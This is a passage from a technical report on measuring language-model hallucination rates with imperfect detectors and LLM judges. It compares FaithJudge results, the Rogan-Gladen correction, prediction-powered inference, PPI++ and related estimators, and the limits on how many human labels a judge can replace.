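| Human label | Summaries | FaithJudge flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40% |
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 27 | 13% |

If only unwanted summaries count as hallucinated and the two doubtful groups are left out, FaithJudge has a recall of 81% and a specificity of 87%, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Without annotated examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 69% on the same summaries with the best prompt the researchers tried.

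FaithJudge flagged 421 of the 750 summaries, or 56%, while people had labelled 53% unwanted. The totals are close because misses and false alarms largely cancelled out, but this didn't happen for every generator. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people did. A detector can therefore be nearly right about the overall rate and still give unfair rates for individual models, which is a serious fault in a leaderboard.

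On these difficult articles, even a model that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of about 13%.

Needing human annotations for every article is less of a burden for a leaderboard than for live traffic, because Tamber and colleagues can reuse their annotations each time a developer releases a new model. But the annotations may become less useful over time, because future models may make mistakes that none of the ten annotated models made.

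#### A different judge or a different task

Tamber and colleagues also built a FaithJudge leaderboard with 511 items per model. It combines FaithBench summaries with RAGTruth's three tasks (summaries, questions and structured data). They had three models judge their own and one another's answers to test whether judges favour their own.

| Model under test | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini-2.0-flash | Judged by Llama-4-maverick |
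|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-4-maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

There is little sign of favouritism, since Gemini-2.0-flash ranked itself slightly behind o3-mini. But the rate for o3-mini ranges from 5.7% to 18.4% depending on the judge, although the answers and annotations were the same each time. All three judges put Llama-4-maverick last and disagree only about the first two places, so for these three models the ranking is much more dependable than any of the rates.

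The task affects the rate even more. With o3-mini as the judge, an experimental version of Gemini-2.5-pro had a hallucination rate of 25% on FaithBench summaries (18 of 72), 9% on RAGTruth summaries (14 of 150) and under 1% on questions (1 of 139). A company whose product answers short questions would learn little from a rate based on difficult summaries. The RAGTruth rates may also be higher than usual, because the researchers left out sources for which people had found no hallucination in any model's answer.

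Reasoning models also look better on the FaithJudge leaderboard than on Vectara's main one. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the hallucination rate is 6.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 6.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 9.8% for a later version of DeepSeek's R1, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, and 16.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. The two leaderboards don't directly contradict each other, because they use different models, articles and tasks. But FaithJudge flags only 40% of summaries with benign additions, so a model that mainly adds true facts would probably do better with it than with a strict detector. That would fit Xu and Mendelevitch's explanation for R1's high rate on the main leaderboard.

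### When a lower rate only means lower recall

Suppose a company replaces its generator but keeps the same detector, and the measured hallucination rate falls by more than a quarter, from 10.5% to 7.5%. The new generator may still hallucinate just as often as the old one.

The table shows how this can happen. Each invented generator writes 1,000 answers.

| Generator | True rate | Recall | Specificity | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured rate |
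|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 60% | 95% | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |
| New, equally good | 10% | 30% | 95% | 30 | 45 | 7.5% |
| New, worse | 15% | 30% | 95% | 45 | 42.5 | 8.8% |
| New, equally good but paraphrases more | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60 | 90 | 15% |

In the second row, the generator makes as many errors as the old one, but they are subtler, so the detector catches 30 instead of 60. The number of users who receive an undetected hallucination rises from 40 to 70 while the measured rate falls. The third generator hallucinates 50% more often than the old one and still appears better. At 30% recall, a new generator's true rate would have to reach 22% before its measured rate matched the old one's 10.5%.

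The last row shows the opposite mistake. The new generator is as accurate as the old one, but its style causes twice as many false alarms, so the company might reject a good model.

A drop in recall from 60% to 30% is plausible. *Variation in Verification* found an even steeper drop on mathematics answers, though the drop is probably smaller for summaries.

FaithBench shows that a detector can report a hallucination rate far below the one people find. Of the summaries that people had labelled either consistent or as containing an unwanted hallucination, 66% contained one. HHEM-2.1-Open, with an implied recall of about 8% and specificity of about 97% on whole summaries, would have reported a rate of about 6%. This is close to a worst case, and Vectara's current detector may do better.

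## Can a measured hallucination rate be corrected?

A developer who knows a detector's recall and specificity can use simple algebra to estimate the true hallucination rate from the measured one. Learning the recall and specificity for a particular generator is harder because it takes human labels. For a good generator, it can take more labels than measuring the rate by hand.

### Working back from the measured rate

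The measured rate m depends on the true rate t, recall r and specificity s:

m = rt + (1 − s)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives m = (r + s − 1)t + (1 − s), which rearranges to

t = (m + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the share of sound answers that the detector wrongly flags. The denominator is Youden's J. An imperfect detector shrinks real differences in hallucination rate because it multiplies them by J, and dividing by J restores their size.

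In case B, the measured rate was 6.1%, recall was 60% and specificity was 95%. The numerator is 0.061 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.011 and the denominator is 0.55, so the corrected rate is 0.011 / 0.55 = 2%, which matches the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to show whether an uncorrected rate is too high or too low. The measured and true rates are equal only when the true rate is (1 − s) / (2 − r − s), which is about 11% for this detector. The measured rate overstates true rates below 11% and understates those above it.

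### Using an old recall figure on a new generator

The correction works in case B because the recall figure is right. In case C, the new generator has the same true rate but recall is only 30%, so the measured rate is 5.5%. A developer who still assumed 60% recall would calculate 0.005 / 0.55, or 0.9%. The correct recall gives 0.005 / 0.25, or 2%.

The correction makes the comparison more misleading. The new generator is no better than the old one, but its raw rate is slightly lower, at 5.5% against 6.1%. After correction, its rate is less than half the old one's, at 0.9% against 2%, because dividing by J enlarges any difference between the raw rates, whether or not it is real.

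Small errors in the assumed specificity distort the corrected rate even more when hallucinations are rare. If recall stayed at 60% but the new generator's style lowered specificity from 95% to 94%, the measured rate would be 7.1%, and correcting it with the old figures would give 3.8%, nearly double the true rate of 2%. If specificity had instead risen to 97%, the corrected rate would be −1.6%, an impossible value that would at least make the error obvious.

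The calibration set, the human-labelled sample that supplies the recall and specificity, therefore has to come from the generator under test. Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing a calibration set, because they show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets have different shares of wrong answers. In their simulation, 50% of the test answers were right, and the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to the true value, while three alternatives that also used calibration data moved away from it.

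This is useful, but it assumes that the judge treats wrong answers the same way in both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers normally keep the same judge and prompt. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail if answers differ in length or style, and suggest calibrating separately for short and long answers, for example. But separate calibration wouldn't help with errors that have become harder to spot in answers of the same length, and *Variation in Verification* found that stronger generators make such errors.

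Fiedler shows that a shared calibration can give very poor results. Fiedler used Mistral Large's marks to estimate how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
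| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out any lead. With separate calibrations, the interval no longer wrongly excluded a Gemma lead, but it was too wide to be useful.

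A developer could have predicted the biology failure, because the judge's J clearly differed between the two models. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared calibration still produced a confident wrong result. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration. Comparing J values also requires some labelled answers from each model, so sharing a calibration saves less work than it seems to.

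### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

Even with the right calibration set, recall and specificity are only estimates. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of uncertainty: the sample of answers that the detector judged, the estimate of recall and the estimate of specificity. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√[ m(1 − m)/n + t²r(1 − r)/h + (1 − t)²s(1 − s)/g ] / (r + s − 1)

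where n is the number of answers the detector judged, and h and g are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the calibration set.

Suppose that in case B the detector judged 1,000 answers, and people labelled 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers for calibration. The corrected rate of 2% then has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from zero to about 10%. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because almost every answer is sound and an error in that estimate affects the correction for all the sound answers.

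Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an uneven calibration set. The developer first labels at least ten hallucinated and ten sound answers, roughly estimates recall and specificity from them, and uses those estimates to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. For case B, their rule would assign about 31 of 200 labels to hallucinated answers and 169 to sound ones, which would narrow the margin of error from 8.1 points to 6.5.

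Measuring the detector's recall requires a sample of hallucinated answers, and nobody knows which answers are hallucinated until someone has read them. At a true rate of 2%, someone would have to read about 1,550 answers to find 31 hallucinated ones. Choosing them from the answers the detector flagged would be quicker, but the measured recall would then be 100%, because the sample would leave out every hallucination the detector missed.

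The corrected intervals are accurate when the assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and accepted 90% of right ones, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate. Intervals built from the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except near the few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

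#### When human labels alone do better

If people are labelling answers anyway, they could simply label a random sample and report the share that is hallucinated. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has the smaller variance. If the detector's recall and specificity both equal q, the calibration sample is large and random, and unlabelled answers are unlimited, the condition is

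t(1 − t) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

To meet this standard at a true rate of 50%, the most favourable case, a detector needs recall and specificity both above 85%. At a true rate of 10% both must be at least 93%, and at 2% both must be above 98%. Few of the detectors described so far come close to these figures.

Lee and colleagues also checked seven current LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of preferences between answers. Whether a judge is worth correcting can evidently depend on the task.

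#### A weak signal, or none

The standard error has J in the denominator, so it grows quickly as the detector gets worse. At a J of 0.55, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected rate. At 0.09, the value Fiedler found for Gemma's biology answers, it becomes 11 points. When J is zero, the detector flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

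A measured rate of zero can't be corrected either. When m = 0, the numerator is s − 1, which is zero if the detector never raises false alarms and negative otherwise. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the ordering agent, whose gate flagged nothing despite many confirmed defects.

If a detector's recall is known and reasonably high, finding no hallucinations puts an upper limit on the true rate. For example, if a detector with 60% recall flags none of 1,000 answers, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.5%. But the gate's recall was indistinguishable from zero, so the absence of flags set no upper limit.

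Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that flags 10% of conversations. If its recall were 18% to 22% and its specificity 95% to 100%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. They hadn't measured specificity, and they calculated recall over recurring patterns instead of conversations, so the range shows only how much such a gate could be missing.

### Correcting with the detector's average error

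Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating recall and specificity. It measures how far the detector's rate is off on a labelled sample and shifts the overall rate by that amount. With the generator from case C it might go like this:

1. The detector judges a large set of unlabelled answers and flags 5.5% of them.
2. People label a random sample of 500 other answers from the same generator and find 10 hallucinated, or 2.0%.
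3. The detector judges those 500 answers too. It flags 27, or 5.4%, made up of 3 hallucinated answers and 24 sound ones. The mean error, human label minus detector verdict, is −3.4 points.
4. The developer adds the mean error to the detector's rate on the large set, which gives 5.5 − 3.4 = 2.1%.

The detector's low recall does not bias the corrected rate as long as the labelled sample is random, because the sample then contains the same kinds of subtle errors as the rest of the answers. If people labelled only suspicious-looking answers, the detector's average error on them would be a poor estimate of its average error on the rest.

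A poor detector can still make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone, so a refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (detector's rate on the unlabelled answers − detector's rate on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. With plenty of unlabelled answers, the λ that minimises the variance is t(1 − t)J / (m(1 − m)), which the developer estimates from the data. In case C this λ is only about 0.09, so using the detector barely changes the estimate from the 2.0% that people found.

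*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The formulas give the number of labels each method needs for a margin of error of one percentage point, assuming a random labelled sample and unlimited unlabelled answers. Specificity is 95% in all three cases.

| Method | Case A: true rate 10%, recall 60% | Case B: true rate 2%, recall 60% | Case C: true rate 2%, recall 30% |
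|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3,460 | 750 | 750 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8,480 | 6,520 | 31,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3,260 | 2,130 | 2,370 |
| PPI++ | 2,460 | 680 | 740 |

For the two better generators, both Rogan-Gladen and the original prediction-powered method do worse than using human labels alone. PPI++ does better than human labels alone in every column, but in case C it saves only about ten labels.

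The ordering of the three corrections holds generally. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that, when labels and verdicts are both yes or no, PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any method of this broad type.

In simulations with 2,000 items, of which 1% to 10% had labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original method. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on each kind of item, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

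Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes in each pairing. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals were close to useless. But the 40 to 50 human labels alone would give an interval no wider than about 0.26 by the standard formula, so the judges' verdicts don't seem to have narrowed the PPI++ intervals.

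The advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it could let a company reuse old labels. If a detector's recall and specificity were the same for every generator, the company could calibrate once and correct the rate of each new model without more labeling, whereas prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels every time. But there is evidence that recall falls as generators improve, which makes reusing old labels a poor choice for the comparisons companies most want to make.

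Fresh labels don't guarantee an accurate estimate either. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, though its interval included the true lead of 0.3. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a more flattering estimator.

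### Limiting the detector's possible error rates

Another approach uses maximum likelihood to estimate the true hallucination rate and the detector's recall and false-alarm rate together. It finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. Each labelled answer is counted as a catch, a miss, a false alarm or a correct pass, and each unlabelled answer as flagged or not flagged. With few labels, the estimated recall and false-alarm rate can be implausible.

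In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prevent this by restricting recall and the false-alarm rate to ranges calculated from the labelled answers. For each rate, they start by treating every value as equally likely, update on the labels, and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. If the detector caught 6 of 10 labelled hallucinations, for example, they would restrict its recall to between about 42% and 74%. The range narrows as more answers are labelled.

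A range that is too narrow may exclude the true recall and bias the estimate, while a very wide one hardly constrains it. Shen and colleagues accept some bias because the lower variance can reduce the total error. In their tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

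An unbiased method would need about 10% more labels to reduce mean squared error by 9%, and about 43% more to reduce it by 30%. Shen and colleagues' method is worth using for such gains, particularly as it requires only extra computation. It does not correct for a mismatched calibration set, because it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same generator.

### Correcting several judges together

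Jain and colleagues, whose judges accepted most of the invalid feedback on students' programs, developed a correction that uses many judges and generators. They had 14 models judge feedback from all 14, which gave 196 measured rates. Each rate should follow the same equation as before. The unknowns are each generator's true rate and each judge's recall and specificity, 42 in all. A program searches for the values that best fit the 196 rates while staying close to the human figures for any generators that people have annotated. The researchers penalized departures from the human figures ten times as heavily for recall as for specificity, because low recall was the judges' main fault.

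The method was tested by hiding the human labels for some of the six annotated generators and comparing its estimates with those labels. The table shows the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback, averaged over the choices of hidden generators.

| Annotated generators used for calibration | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Five | 1.2 |

With no annotations, the method did worse than the best vote among the judges. One annotated generator was enough to match that vote.

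The 1.2-point average error is less impressive than it sounds. Calibrating on five generators leaves only one to test, so the figure is an average of six single errors, not a worst case. The generators were also very similar, and four of the six had between 92.8% and 93.5% valid feedback. Predicting each generator's rate as the average of the other five, without any judge, would give an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, but it requires running 14 judges and, for the five generators that the researchers annotated themselves, took about 200 hours of human work.

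Like a shared Rogan-Gladen calibration, the regression assumes that each judge's recall and specificity stay the same for every generator. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It held among six models of similar ability, but that is weak evidence that it would hold for a new model that makes subtler errors than any of them.

### How many labels can a detector save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The result holds under these conditions:

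1. Every answer is either right or wrong, and so is every verdict.
2. People label a random sample of answers, and the judge's verdicts on any number of others are available.
3. The estimate is unbiased and depends only on the labels and verdicts, not on the content of the questions.
4. The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right.

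The proof has two parts. First, using the judge helps at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Second, the fourth condition limits ρ² to one half, so the factor is at most two, no matter how many verdicts are collected.

For hallucination detection, the second half of the fourth condition can be restated in terms of precision. The detector's mistakes are its misses plus its false alarms, and the hallucinated answers are its misses plus its catches. If there are at least as many mistakes as hallucinated answers, there must be at least as many false alarms as catches, so precision is 50% or lower. Because precision falls when a generator improves, an unchanged detector's precision can fall below 50%.

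Case A is just above it, with a precision of 57%, and using the detector is equivalent to having 1.4 times as many labels. In cases B and C, precision is 20% and 11%, and the factors are 1.12 and 1.02. The factor can't exceed two, and for most detectors judging a good generator it will be far lower.

Dorner and colleagues found the same in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it was still below two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

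A detector's high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that it will reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a generator hallucinates in 10% of its answers and a detector flags a random 10% of the answers. The measured rate is right, and the detector agrees with the human labels 82% of the time. But it doesn't save any labels, because only human labels could show that the measured rate is right.

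The theorem's limit does not apply to biased methods, such as that of Shen and colleagues, or to judges whose task is much easier than the generator's. If a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the generator, the cap rises from two to four. Comparing an answer with its source may be that much easier than writing the answer, and even a small specialised detector can do it accurately.

Lin and colleagues ran two detectors on real peer reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 raised three false alarms, and the fine-tuned detector raised 252. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, using Claude Opus 4.7 is equivalent to having about 3.5 times as many labels, while using the fine-tuned detector is equivalent to having only 1.06 times as many.
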